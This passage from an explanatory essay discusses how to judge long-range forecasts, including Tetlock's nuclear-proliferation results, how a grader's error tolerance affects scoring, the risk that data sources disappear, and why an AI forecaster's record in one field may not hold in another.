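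The evidence is thin. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the results depend heavily on a few events. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead grew, but it vanished when they assumed a nuclear war. The study shows that some people can forecast some slow-moving events 25 years ahead, but not that forecasters can do so in general.

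Other long-range forecasts are harder to grade because forecasters rarely gave probabilities or said exactly what would count as success. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was roughly 6.1 billion. A grader who allows a 5% error would count this as a success, but one who allows only 2% would not. A futurist's success rate can depend as much on the grader's tolerance as on the futurist's skill.

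Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if an agency stops measuring the quantity. The forecast about colds already has this problem if the United States has no routine count of them. Whoever asks the question should name a data source now, and a substitute in case the first disappears.

### When the record comes from another field

The specialists on borders did not share the nuclear specialists' success, though both groups were forecasting world politics over the same period. Similarly, an AI that forecasts elections and share prices well may do badly on medicine or technology, particularly if those forecasts also look further ahead.

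According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though their methods work well elsewhere. He cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One surprise can't refute a 5% forecast. Repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of a problem, although they may all come from one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress. Some experts dispute that there is a problem.

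These errors are the opposite of those in FBSim, where stronger models predicted too much growth. A correction that lowered growth predictions might improve forecasts of epidemics but worsen forecasts of AI. A developer therefore needs evidence from the same field, or one with similar dynamics, before adjusting a long-range forecast.

The forecast about colds may depend on AI progress too. Suppose the 7% leaves out transformative AI acceleration, which would raise the chance of a halving to 30%. If acceleration has a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 12%. If it has a 40% chance, the overall probability is about 16%. The system's record on ordinary medical questions would not show which figure is more accurate.
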